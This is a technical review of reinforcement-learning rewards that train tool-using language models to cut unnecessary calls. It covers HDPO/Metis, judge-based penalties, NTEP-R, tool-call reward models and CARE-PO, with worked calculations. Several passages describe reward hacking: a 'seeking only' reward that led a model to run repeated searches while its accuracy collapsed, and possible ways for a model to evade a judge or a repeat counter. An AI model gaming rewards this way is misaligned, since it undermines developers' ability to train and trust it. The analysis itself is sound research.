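With a weight of 0.1, efficiency makes little difference between the two correct rollouts. Yan and colleagues show that efficiency's influence in a mixed group shrinks roughly in proportion to the weight, so a developer who cautiously chooses a small weight may get almost no efficiency signal. With a weight of 1, efficiency distorts the accuracy signal, so a correct answer after three calls gets only slightly more support than a wrong answer without any calls. With HDPO, the number of calls affects only how strongly training reinforces a correct answer.

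A gated reward, such as the one in SAAS, already stops a fast wrong answer from earning extra credit. But when every answer in a group is right, a small weight still has an outsized effect under a gated reward. HDPO fixes this too, although Yan and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

Suppose four correct rollouts make 0, 1, 2 and 3 tool calls. With the summed reward, their advantages are about +1.65, −0.07, −0.64 and −0.93 for any positive efficiency weight. With HDPO, they are +0.25, −0.01, −0.10 and −0.14, and halving the weight would halve them. Calculating the advantages separately strengthens the effect of efficiency when differences in accuracy would otherwise outweigh it, and limits that effect when the rollouts don't differ in accuracy.

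### Why HDPO compares only correct rollouts

If wrong rollouts were included in the efficiency comparison with a reward of 0, they would lower the average and make any correct rollout look efficient. For example, a group might have two wrong rollouts and two correct ones, which made one and three calls. Normalising over all four would give the correct rollout with three calls an efficiency advantage of +0.30, while normalising over only the correct ones gives it −1.

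This comparison adapts to whether a question needs tools without a label like the ones in SAAS. If only rollouts with a tool succeed, HDPO compares them with each other and never with a rollout that failed without it. But it doesn't measure how reliable the model is with and without the tool. In the earlier example, the model is right 90% of the time without a call and 95% of the time with one, and each group has two rollouts of each kind. A gated penalty of 0.01 made the average advantage of calling about 1.35 lower than that of not calling. With HDPO it would be about 0.16 lower, which discourages the useful call much less but still discourages it. HDPO would favour calling only with a weight below about 0.06.

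The two goals can still interfere when their advantages are computed separately, because training adds the two effects together in the end. Yan and colleagues' claim that separate advantages entirely eliminate interference is therefore too strong. In a group of 16 with one wrong answer, 14 correct answers without tools and one correct answer after a single call, the correct answer that used a tool gets a combined advantage of about −0.30. Training would discourage that answer, which ASPO's limit would prevent.

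They also describe an "implicit curriculum" in which accuracy is supposed to dominate early in training, when the model rarely has two correct answers to compare, and efficiency comes in later. Their choice of training questions makes this doubtful. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly one to seven times in eight attempts. Even a question that the model gets right one time in eight would yield two or more correct answers in about 61% of groups of 16. If the model was about that capable when HDPO training began, the efficiency advantage would have been active almost from the start. SAAS, by contrast, applies no penalty in the first stage.

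### What fell from 98% to 2%

The abstract of *Act Wisely* describes the drop from 98% to 2% as a reduction in tool invocations, but the introduction describes these figures as rates of redundant tool invocations, 98% for standard GRPO and 2% for Metis. The first measure could be the share of questions on which the model calls a tool. The second requires deciding which calls were redundant, and Yan and colleagues don't explain how they did that.

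Accio-Lab's project page, *Act Wisely*, repeats the wording of the abstract. Yan and colleagues' code description lists the figures under "Tool Calls" and explains them as a reduction in "blind" calls. Neither page names the test that produced the percentages, and the paper's tables contain no call rates. The figures support a large reduction on some test, but not a claim that Metis makes 98% fewer useless calls in general.

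The 98% baseline is also unusually high for GRPO. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that its models used tools in only about 20% to 35% of rollouts during GRPO training, and it treats too little practice with tools as the problem. How often a model calls tools after GRPO evidently depends on the model, the tasks and the examples it imitated beforehand.

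Other parts of the Metis recipe also discourage tool calls. For the cold start, Yan and colleagues removed tool-use examples whose questions the original model answered correctly in all eight attempts without tools. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to reject examples with pointless calls, such as rotating an image that was already clear, and added examples of reasoning without tools. The system prompt includes instructions to minimise unnecessary tool use and not to call tools to confirm what the model already knows. If the GRPO baseline had the same examples and prompt, these measures did little by themselves, and the efficiency advantage caused most of the drop in calls. Yan and colleagues say that the models in their accuracy comparison shared the same training data, but they don't say whether the 98% comes from that comparison.

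### Did Metis become more accurate?

That comparison varies only the efficiency weight. A weight of 0 gives standard GRPO on accuracy. The table gives scores in percent, and the last row is their unweighted average.

| Test | Original model | Weight 0 | Weight 0.10 | Weight 0.15 | Weight 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 86.4 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 87.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 78.9 | 81.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 82.5 |
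| HR-Bench 8K | 74.6 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| CharXiv, reasoning questions | 46.3 | 51.0 | 52.7 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| MathVista | 76.3 | 76.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| Average | 72.5 | 75.4 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 75.8 |

Metis, with a weight of 0.15, scored 2.4 points higher on average than the model trained only for accuracy (a weight of 0). The other two weights, 0.10 and 0.20, also raised the average, but 0.20 raised it by only 0.5 points, and both did worse than a weight of 0 on V\*. If the researchers chose 0.15 because it scored best on these tests, 2.4 points probably overestimates the gain.

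They conclude that removing noisy calls directly improves accuracy. That is possible, since a bad crop or a misleading search result can spoil an otherwise correct answer. But they don't report how many calls each of these five models made, or how often a call turned a right answer into a wrong one. The efficiency advantage also provides a training signal when every answer to a question is correct, which standard GRPO does not, and this might affect accuracy in other ways.

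Some of Yan and colleagues' explanations are hard to reconcile with a call rate of 2%. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, Metis scored 65.2%, compared with 38.8% for the original model. They attribute the gain to Metis's use of Python. If Metis called tools on only 2% of those problems, the calls could account for at most about 2 of the 26 points. Either Metis used tools much more often on WeMath or most of the improvement came from better reasoning without tools.

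The tests also leave out search, where avoiding tools would do the most harm. About 36% of the questions for reinforcement learning involved searching, but the 13 reported tests cover images, documents, mathematics and logic. In two printed examples, Metis searches sensibly for the year an artwork was completed and the width of the inner chamber in the tomb of Cyrus the Great, but two examples can't show how often it fails to search when it should.

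Yan and colleagues also did not train a model with the summed reward that they criticise. Their experiments compare HDPO with training that has no efficiency reward. The results show that adding an efficiency reward can help, but not whether separate advantages work better than a gated penalty in a single reward.

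## A judge that decides whether each call was necessary: the Spurious Tool Use experiment

SAAS and Metis infer whether a question needs a tool from the model's own successes and failures. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) instead used a second language model to judge whether each call was necessary. They had trained a model on data in which every factual question came with an irrelevant label, and it learned to search when it saw the label, even on mathematics problems. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each call the judge considered unnecessary almost eliminated these searches. But they report the penalty's results only for mathematics, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would have looked just as good.

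### The same question with and without a cue

The training set combines 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, which usually benefit from a search, with 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath, which benefit from a Python interpreter. Yang and colleagues added a short text cue to every question of one type and none of the other. The cue gives no information about whether the question needs a tool.

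Three of the cues suggest searching: a label that looks like an entry in a web index ("WEB_INDEX_742"), the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in search-based systems. The other three suggest code: the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the tag "CODE". Each cue had its own training run of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which used GRPO with eight rollouts per question and a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

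GRPO can't separate the cue from the question. When a search leads to a correct answer, training makes searching more likely in that context, which includes the cue. No mathematics problem in training carries the cue, so training provides no signal that searching is pointless when the two appear together.

To measure the cue's effect, the researchers gave the trained model each test question twice, once with the cue and once without, and compared how often it searched. Only the cue differed, so any difference in search rate beyond chance came from it. The model might have reacted to the cue even before training, so they ran the same comparison on the original model and on one trained without cues. In both, the cue changed the search rate on mathematics problems by less than 2 percentage points.

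The table shows the results for the models trained with a search cue on the factual questions. GSM8K was not in the training set and contains simpler mathematics problems than DeepMath. Differences are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Cue | Test | Search rate with cue | Search rate without | Difference | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
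| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6 | 2.7 | +19.9 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1 | 0.9 | +39.2 | 83.0 | 84.4 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4 | 1.7 | +21.7 | 48.8 | 57.4 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5 | 0.0 | +9.5 | 81.6 | 93.4 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | DeepMath | 9.5 | 1.8 | +7.7 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | GSM8K | 21.3 | 1.2 | +20.1 | 86.4 | 89.2 |

The web-index label had the largest effect on searching but hardly changed accuracy. On GSM8K, it raised the search rate by 39.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably miss the extra searches. An outcome reward barely penalizes them, because the model can ignore the search results and still solve the problem.

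The answer tags lowered accuracy more, but searching can't explain the whole drop. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 11.8 points, and the extra searches could account for at most 9.5 of them if the search rate is the share of questions on which the model searched. On DeepMath, the instruction also lowered the accuracy of the original model by 3.6 points and that of the model trained without cues by 5.2, although neither searched much, so the format itself seems to make these problems harder.

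### Why the model learned a habit for search but not for code

Code cues attached to the mathematics problems had little effect on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the notebook header changed the rate of Python calls by −0.3 points and the "CODE" tag by +0.7. The opening line of a script raised the rate by 5.2 points, but it raised the rate by 4.1 points in the model trained without cues, so little of the increase came from training with cues.

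Yang and colleagues attribute this to how well the model had learned each task. During training, its validation accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. They propose that the model associates a cue with a tool only when it has learned to use that tool well. To check whether the code cues were instead just weaker, they swapped the cues, putting the code cues on factual questions and the search cues on mathematics problems.

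For each condition, this table shows the range of changes across the three cues and two test sets. The first row covers unneeded searches on mathematics problems, and the second covers unneeded Python calls on factual questions.

| Questions that carried the cue in training | Search cues | Code cues |
|---|---|---|
| Factual (accuracy improved) | +7.7 to +39.2 | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| Mathematics (accuracy did not improve) | −1.2 to +2.2 | −0.3 to +5.2 |

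The first row shows that the cue's meaning matters a great deal. A notebook header accompanied every factual question as reliably as the web-index label did, but it produced almost no unneeded searches. In such a short run (30 training steps, or about two passes over the data), reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen associations the model already has.

The evidence about competence is weaker, because the two rows differ in the tool and the type of question as well as in how much the model learned. The original model could also solve 58% of the DeepMath problems and 90% of the GSM8K problems, so it was already fairly competent at mathematics. A narrower explanation is that GRPO kept reinforcing search because it often turned a wrong factual answer into a right one, whereas running Python rarely changed whether an answer was right. Testing the same cue at several points in a longer run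 would show whether the habit grows with skill.

The researchers also varied what share of the training questions with the answer tags were factual. At 80%, the tags still raised searching on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70% the effect was zero, and at 60% and 50% it was about 1 to 2 points. The drop between 80% and 70% looks like a threshold, but it comes from one cue and a single run at each level.

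The cues are artificial, but a developer could easily create one by accident. For example, combining search questions that require answer tags with mathematics problems in another format would make the format correlate perfectly with the tool. It is unknown whether the habit would persist with a larger and more varied training set. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 questions, with one run per condition.

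### A charge of 0.5 for each unnecessary call

The remedy adds a call penalty based on the verdicts of GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 for each call judged unnecessary

The judge sees the question, the name of the tool and the query or code. Under its instructions, a call counts as necessary only if even a capable model would fail to answer correctly without the tool. Trivial arithmetic, formatting and double-checking count as unnecessary. Necessary calls earn nothing extra, because a bonus might encourage the model to make calls for their own sake.

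| Calls judged unnecessary | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A correct answer with two unnecessary calls therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer with no calls, and a correct answer with three gets a lower one. Suppose a group of four has one correct rollout with no calls, one correct rollout with three unnecessary calls and two wrong rollouts with no calls. The advantages are +1.61, −1.15, −0.23 and −0.23, so training discourages the second correct answer five times as strongly as each wrong one. The penalty per search in SAAS is a tenth as large and applies only to fully correct answers.

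After training with this penalty, the model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics tests that carried a cue. On GSM8K with the web-index label, the rate fell from 40.1% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. But accuracy on the same problems without the label also rose, from 84.4% to 88.8%, although the model had rarely searched on those. Some of the improvement therefore has another cause, possibly variation between runs.

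Yang and colleagues say that the penalty preserved or improved accuracy relative to the model trained without cues. This is mostly right, but on DeepMath with the web-index label the penalized model scored lower, at 55.2% compared with 59.0% for the model trained without cues.

The larger gap in the evidence is the lack of reported results for the penalized models on factual questions. A flat penalty for every search might have produced the same figures on mathematics. The judge teaches the model to be selective only if the model still searches when it should, which the reported results don't show. This matters because *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use suppress necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments containing both tasks that need a tool and tasks that don't,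 and the penalty needs to be tested on a similar mix.

If the cue is known, a developer could use a simpler remedy and mix the formats in the training data, since the habit disappeared when 30% of the training questions with the answer tags were mathematics problems. The judge, however, can also work against cues that nobody has noticed.

### When the judge is wrong

Yang and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5 Nano's verdicts were right. Its instructions could also cause systematic errors, because it was told to consider what a competent model could do rather than what the model being trained can do. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model answered only about a quarter of the Natural Questions items correctly. A larger model knows many more of those facts, so the judge could consider a search unnecessary even when the small model had no other way to find the answer.

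Suppose the model is right 25% of the time from memory and 55% of the time after one search. If the judge labels the search necessary, searching earns more on average than guessing. If the judge labels it unnecessary, the 0.50 penalty reduces the average reward for searching from 0.55 to 0.05, while guessing earns 0.25. Searching and guessing earn the same on average if the judge labels 60% of searches unnecessary, or 30% if the model needs two searches to reach the same accuracy.

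This problem would remain even if the judge's average error rate were low. The judge bases its verdict mainly on the question, so it will probably repeat a mistake across all eight rollouts. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so if all eight are wrong, a mistaken verdict would teach the model to stop searching on a question it can't yet answer.

Accepting an unnecessary call is a less harmful mistake, because the call simply goes unpenalized, as it would under an outcome reward. But since the judge reads the query or code, a model could avoid the penalty by making a simple calculation look complicated. The judge is instructed not to rely on whether the input looks reasonable, and there is no evidence that the model did this.

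SAAS avoids the mismatch between the judge's knowledge and the model's by disabling search and checking whether the model can still answer. *Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) raises the same objection to outside judges and instead trains a critic on the model's own rollouts. Its method, CARL, divides each rollout at the points where the model calls a tool and where it finishes summarising the result. At each point, the critic estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct. The change in that estimate from one point to the next becomes the advantage of the text between them.

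If the estimate is 30% before a search, 70% once the results arrive and 65% after the model summarises them, the query gets +0.40 and the summary −0.05. If the final answer is correct, the last part gets +0.35. These add up to 0.70, the difference between the reward of 1 and the initial estimate of 30%. A search on a question the model can already answer barely changes the estimate, so it gets an advantage near zero. CARL has no call penalty, but it doesn't reward a useless call just because the rollout succeeded.

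On questions that the original model could answer without tools, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CARL called tools 53% less often than a Search-R1 model trained with PPO, and it was 9.8 points more accurate. Kumar and colleagues counted a question as answerable without tools if at least one of five attempts succeeded. This standard is lenient, since a model that guesses correctly 20% of the time would pass it 67% of the time. The critic needs practice rollouts, some with tools required and some with tools forbidden, but no labels from people or other models.

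### NTEP-R: credit for each piece of evidence

A judge can also work from a list of what the model needs to find out. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (September 2026) introduces a reward based on this approach, NTEP-R, for models that answer questions about images by cropping them, searching for similar images or searching for text. Each training question has a "necessary tool-evidence path" that lists the evidence required, the tool expected to supply each piece and the information the model should extract.

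For a question about the Nintendo Switch release date of a game shown in a picture, the path might require identifying the game and then finding that date. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the paths from the model's own practice rollouts. It removed unnecessary calls from successful attempts and added missing steps to failed ones. This produced 7,774 paths, 38% of them from failed attempts. The main model trained on the 4,855 paths that required no cropping.

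During training, another language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, checks whether each call seeks a required piece of evidence and whether the model's next reasoning step captures the information. For a path with N pieces, the tool term is

0.5 × (0.7 × pieces captured + 0.3 × pieces sought − 0.3 × off-target calls − 0.1 × repeated calls) ÷ N

Only the first call towards a piece of evidence earns credit for seeking it. The table shows the rewards for a question with two required pieces, assuming a correct answer is worth 1 and ignoring formatting.

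| Rollout | Tool term | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, both pieces captured in two calls | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| Same, plus one repeated call | 0.475 | 1.475 |
| Same, plus one off-target call | 0.425 | 1.425 |
| Correct from memory, no calls | 0 | 1.000 |
| Wrong, both pieces captured in two calls | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The penalty for one bad call is at most 0.075 here, compared with 0.5 in the Spurious Tool Use experiment, so a mistaken verdict does less harm. The penalty for repeats is also small enough that, after a failed search for a piece of evidence, a second search raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-seven chance of succeeding.

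NTEP-R has the opposite weakness of rewarding required calls even when the model doesn't need them, because a correct answer from memory earns 0.5 less than one that follows the path. Only five of the 4,855 paths require no tool. The paths also stay fixed, although SAAS's results show that a model learns to answer more questions without tools during training.

The next table shows accuracy, in percent, for three versions of the reward. "Seeking only" rewards calls that target the right evidence, but does not reward capturing it or penalize repeats.

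| Training | Search questions | Visual questions | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and format only | 58.0 | 85.1 | 3.11 |
| Seeking only | 34.6 | 83.4 | 5.36 |
| Full NTEP-R | 59.4 | 83.4 | 1.55 |

The full reward halved the number of tool calls compared with rewarding only the answer and format, and overall accuracy was almost the same. The comparison is not exact, because the model rewarded only for answer and format trained on about half as many questions.

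The version that rewarded only seeking is a clear case of reward hacking, because its tool reward rose late in training while its answer reward collapsed. In the Nintendo example, this model found the release date with its first search and then ran eight more, while the model trained with the full reward searched only once. The rise in tool reward is hard to explain with the published formula, which rewards only the first call towards each piece, so this version may have rewarded repeated calls as well.

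The main model, NTEP-8B, averaged 70.3% on seven test sets, compared with 68.3% for SenseNova-MARS-8B, the best of the other trained agents. It made fewer calls on both search questions (1.89 versus 2.54) and visual questions (1.08 versus 1.86). In a sample of 300 rollouts per model, the judge labeled 78.8% of NTEP-8B's calls as both necessary and used, compared with 69.0% for SenseNova-MARS-8B.

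Testing the model without tools gives some reason to doubt that label for visual questions. On HR-Bench 4K, NTEP-8B answered 79.4% of questions correctly with all tools removed and 81.2% with them, but when it had tools it cropped the image about once per question. Most of those crops were probably unnecessary. Tools helped much more on search questions, raising accuracy on the MMSearch test set from 14.6% to 63.7%.

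A human check of 100 of the judge's decisions found 97% agreement. It covered the scoring of answers and the labels used to analyse calls, but not the two verdicts that determine the training reward.

### The Tool-call Reward Model, and how a judge can teach a model to avoid calls

Both of these rewards rely on a general-purpose language model throughout training. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Proof-of-Use, train a small specialised judge instead. DeepSeek-R1 answers questions with tools, then labels each of its own calls 1 or 0 for necessity and 1 or 0 for quality. The team multiplies the two labels, so a call counts as good only if it is both necessary and well made. The small model learns to predict the probability that a call is good.

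For search, 10,000 labelled rollouts were enough to train a 3-billion-parameter judge. For code, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on 20,000 rollouts. People checked the labels on 100 rollouts and found that 89% of the necessity labels and 89% of the quality labels were correct. Running the judge made each training step about 9% longer.

"Necessary" has a looser meaning here than in the Spurious Tool Use experiment. A call counts as necessary if it helps with the task, even if a competent model could have done the task without it. The labelling instructions for code accept a program that checks a result worked out by hand, whereas GPT-5 Nano's instructions count such a check as unnecessary.

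With PPO, each call adds 0.05 times its score to the reward, so a perfect call adds 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer. The necessity label limits how much this bonus encourages extra calls. When Ma and colleagues rewarded quality alone, a 3-billion-parameter search model made 3.96 calls per question and averaged 31.1% across seven test sets. With both the quality and necessity labels, it made 2.75 calls and averaged 34.9%, compared with 32.8% for the outcome reward alone. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.3 lowered the average to 30.6%.

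Ma and colleagues warn that the obvious approach with GRPO, pooling the scores of all the calls in a group and normalising them together, teaches the model to make fewer calls. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes, so pooling makes them look bad even when they are good for their position.

Suppose two rollouts make two calls each. The first calls score 0.9 and 0.8, and the second calls score 0.6 and 0.5. If all four scores are normalised together, the first calls get +1.26 and +0.63 and the second calls get −0.63 and −1.26. Training would discourage both second calls, and a model could avoid the negative values by stopping after one call. The team instead compares first calls only with first calls and second calls only with second calls. The better call in each pair then gets +1 and the worse gets −1, so the better second call gets +1 instead of −0.63.

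They apply the weight, 0.01 for GRPO, after this normalisation, so it keeps its effect, as the weight on efficiency does in Metis.

In a direct comparison, the pooled version averaged 2.36 calls per question and 41.2% accuracy, while the version that compares calls by position averaged 2.72 calls and 42.5%. The table of call counts is labelled PPO, probably by mistake, since PPO has no groups to pool. The gains over an outcome reward were also modest with GRPO. Average accuracy on the search tests rose from 42.3% to 43.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 46.9% to 48.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On mathematics with Python, the larger model improved from 52.2% to 53.7%.

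## Call budgets for long tasks: CARE-PO

A developer can decide before training how many calls a task should take and penalize the model relative to that number, instead of judging each call during training. CARE-PO, released in November 2026, sets such a budget for every training task. On GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, its 9-billion-parameter model made 46% to 59% fewer calls than before training without a significant loss of accuracy, but it did lose accuracy on shorter questions. CARE-PO did not train a comparison model rewarded only for correct answers, so we can't tell how the budget itself affected accuracy.

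### What counts as a removable call

Ye and colleagues began with 221 GAIA rollouts by two sizes of Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model. A different model, Qwen3.8-27B, read each rollout and marked a call as redundant if deleting it or merging it with a neighbouring call would not break the chain of evidence. It marked at least one call in 82.8% of the rollouts, and 68.0% of all calls.

Nobody reran the tasks without those calls. Suppose a model looks for a figure on two plausible websites and finds it on the second. The judge can delete the first search from the finished record, but the model could not have known which site to try first. Likewise, the judge can merge two searches, but the model may not have been able to write the combined query in advance. The 68% is therefore closer to the possible savings for a model that already knew where to look than for a real one.

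The judge is more trustworthy on repeated calls. In a later round of labelling, Ye and colleagues compared its verdicts with a mechanical rule that flags near-duplicate calls. The judge marked 99.8% of the flagged calls as removable. But the rule flagged only 1,307 of 7,964 calls, so this check doesn't cover most of the judge's verdicts.

*ToolGate* (2026) uses a behavioural test on agents that work with images, making the agent choose an answer immediately before and after each call. The choice went from wrong to right after 11.8% of calls, went from right to wrong after 9.9%, and stayed the same after 78.3%. This test measures a call's effect on the model instead of relying on an opinion, but it has the opposite weakness, because it can miss useful calls. For example, the first of two necessary searches may leave the answer unchanged and still make the second one possible.

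Ye and colleagues divide the waste into three types. The table covers the 183 rollouts that contained waste, and a rollout can appear in more than one row.

| Form of waste | Rollouts | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new | 166 | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 116 | 68.1% |
| Clues that the model never followed up | 76 | 73.7% |

The most common and least harmful form includes running irrelevant searches, reconfirming facts that already have sufficient evidence, and splitting one query into several.

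Repeated calls do the most damage when the model loops until it reaches the 20-call limit without giving an answer. In one published rollout, only 5 of the 20 calls advanced the task. Six sets of search results included a link to the World Bank table the model needed, but it never opened the link.

### How CARE-PO sets the budget and the reward

Each training task comes with a successful rollout from a public dataset. A language model reduces that rollout to its essential steps, and the number of steps becomes the budget. The language model also lists the facts the agent has to retrieve, leaving out common knowledge. A second prompt instructs a language model to assume the budget is too low and to check, among other things, that every step uses only names found in the question or in earlier results.

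Ye and colleagues trained on 300 tasks with budgets of 3, 4 or 5. The original rollouts had used 7 to 12 calls. The reward has this form:

reward = value × (1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u)))

u = charged calls ÷ budget + share of the required evidence missing

The value is 1 for a correct answer and up to 0.30 for a wrong one, as partial credit for the evidence the agent gathered. Tanh is an S-shaped function that ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 at 0, so the factor in brackets stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Any correct answer therefore earns more than 0.5 and any wrong one less than 0.45, however many calls the agent made. The penalty in the Spurious Tool Use experiment had no such lower limit on the reward for a correct answer.

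"Charged calls" counts each call once, or twice if it exactly repeats an earlier one. Repeats get the extra count because they fetch something the model already has and may be the start of a loop. Other calls that return nothing new count only once. A call is a repeat only if its tool and arguments exactly match those of an earlier call after normalisation, so a model could avoid the extra count by changing one word of the query, though the call would still count once.

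The penalty for missing evidence makes skipping the work less attractive. Without it, a lucky guess with no calls would have u = 0 and receive a reward of about 1.38, more than any rollout that used a tool. With it, the guess has u = 1 and receives 1, while a correct answer that gathers all the evidence with half the budget receives 1.23. Useful calls also reduce the penalty, which offsets what they add to u. On a task with a budget of 4 calls and two required facts, a call that finds one of the facts adds 0.25 to u and removes 0.5.

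The factor γ depends on an effort tag in the prompt. With a "low" tag, which is an instruction to prefer fewer calls, γ is 1.5. With a "high" tag, which allows extra calls, γ is about 0.67. Without a tag, γ is 1. After training, users can choose low or high effort with the same model.

For example, a rollout with no effort tag might answer correctly after six calls, one of them an exact repeat. It would be charged for seven calls. The table shows its reward under two budgets, along with two variations.

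| Rollout | Budget of 3 | Budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Six calls, one a repeat, all evidence found | 0.56 | 1.15 |
| Same, without the repeated call | 0.71 | 1.23 |
| Six calls, one a repeat, half the evidence missing | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The budget changes the reward a lot but the advantages much less, because all the rollouts in a group share one budget. Calls within the budget still carry a penalty.

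Suppose every rollout in a group is correct and finds all the evidence, with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 calls and no repeats. With a budget of 3, the standard formula gives advantages of +1.76, +0.44, −0.47, −0.81 and −0.92. With a budget of 10, they are +1.30, +0.77, +0.10, −0.67 and −1.50. Training discourages the eight-call rollout in both cases, even though it is two calls under the larger budget. The budget in CARE-PO therefore mainly sets how the penalty for each additional call changes as calls accumulate, rather than how many calls are allowed.

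Ye and colleagues also add the original successful rollout to each group of eight. Even if the model's own attempts all fail, the group still contains one success that used tools. This should help prevent the model from drifting towards making no calls.

### Results on GAIA and on shorter questions

The table gives the percentage of the 165 GAIA tasks solved, averaged over three runs, with calls per task in brackets. Ye and colleagues wrote their own version of OTC-PO, which compares the number of calls in each rollout with the fewest that have solved the task.

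| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5 (8.27) | 28.1 (4.14) | 31.9 (5.01) | 31.9 (7.60) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2 (8.26) | 40.6 (5.01) | 39.8 (3.42) | 43.8 (4.44) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3 (10.66) | 52.1 (5.57) | 57.4 (5.20) | 54.7 (6.12) |

CARE-PO matched or improved on the original model at every size. Merely stating a call budget in the prompt did worse, lowering the 9B model's accuracy to 35.4% and slightly increasing the number of calls it made.

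The comparison with the original model doesn't separate the effect of the efficiency term from the other effects of reinforcement learning. A model trained with the same tasks and added rollouts, but rewarded only for correct answers, might have gained as much accuracy or more. The comparison with OTC-PO doesn't isolate the efficiency term's effect either, because OTC-PO had no added rollouts and no penalty for missing evidence.

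Over half of the 9B model's savings came from rollouts that used to hit the call limit. Before training, 15.6% of its rollouts hit the limit, and almost all of those gave a wrong answer. With the low tag, the share fell to 1.4%. A long search is often a sign that a model is already failing, and stopping it saves money but doesn't solve the task. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on the same questions and found that those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average. The paper treats this as an association, since agents search for longer partly because they have not found the answer.

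The judge classified 58% of the calls that the low-effort 9B model no longer made as repeats, 20% as returning nothing new, and 21% as necessary. The model dropped about one necessary call per task, or nearly a third of the necessary calls the original model made. Accuracy on GAIA barely changed, so the model may have found ways to reach some answers with fewer calls.

Accuracy did fall on questions with less waste to remove. Ye and colleagues tested the models on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, where most questions need two facts. On all four benchmarks, the 9B model was less accurate after training than before. Its accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA dropped from 75.8% to 63.2% with the low tag and to 70.4% with the high one. With the low tag, it made only one call for every two questions on Bamboogle. The 4B and 27B models had no significant losses. Ye and colleagues point out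 that training cut the 9B model's calls the most, to 23% of the original number with the low tag.

Two ablations with the 9B model show what parts of the reward contribute:

- Without the charge for missing evidence, the low-effort model made 4.00 calls instead of 3.42 and solved almost the same share of tasks (39.6% against 39.8%). All the extra calls were in rollouts with wrong answers.
- With γ set to 1 for both tags, the high-effort model made more calls than before (4.91 instead of 4.44) but solved fewer tasks (40.6% instead of 43.8%).

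During training, the 27B OTC-PO model's calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after step 300, so the table uses an earlier checkpoint. CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls, even in a run of 1,000 steps. Ye and colleagues credit the evidence penalty and the added rollouts with easing this collapse. However, they trained no model without the added rollouts and none with a moving budget, so any of these differences from OTC-PO could be responsible.

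### A margin above the reference solution

A budget can also leave some calls free. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models to operate 20 simulated services, including a bank, a calendar and a file system. Each task has a reference solution. Their method, PROVE, rewards a model for covering the steps of that solution in the right order, which on its own would encourage extra calls, since each one is another chance to match a step. They therefore subtract a penalty for calls above a budget B:

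B = reference calls + half of the reference calls, rounded up

penalty = 0.15 × 0.5 × (calls − B) ÷ B, if calls exceed B

A task with four reference calls has a budget of six. Up to six calls, the penalty is zero, so it creates no reward differences for GRPO to magnify. The seventh call lowers the reward by 0.0125, while covering one more of the four steps adds 0.125, so an extra call raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of covering a missing step.

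About 8% of the training examples can't or shouldn't be solved with the tools provided. On these, the model gets a reward of 1 if it makes no tool call and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on what the reply says, so an unhelpful reply earns as much as a clear explanation. On the other examples, a model that never calls a tool covers no steps.

Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the budget with Qwen3-4B on BFCL Multi-Turn (sequences of function calls), τ²-bench (simulated customer service), and T-Eval (individual tool-use skills such as planning).

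| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full PROVE | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No call penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty with no margin | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

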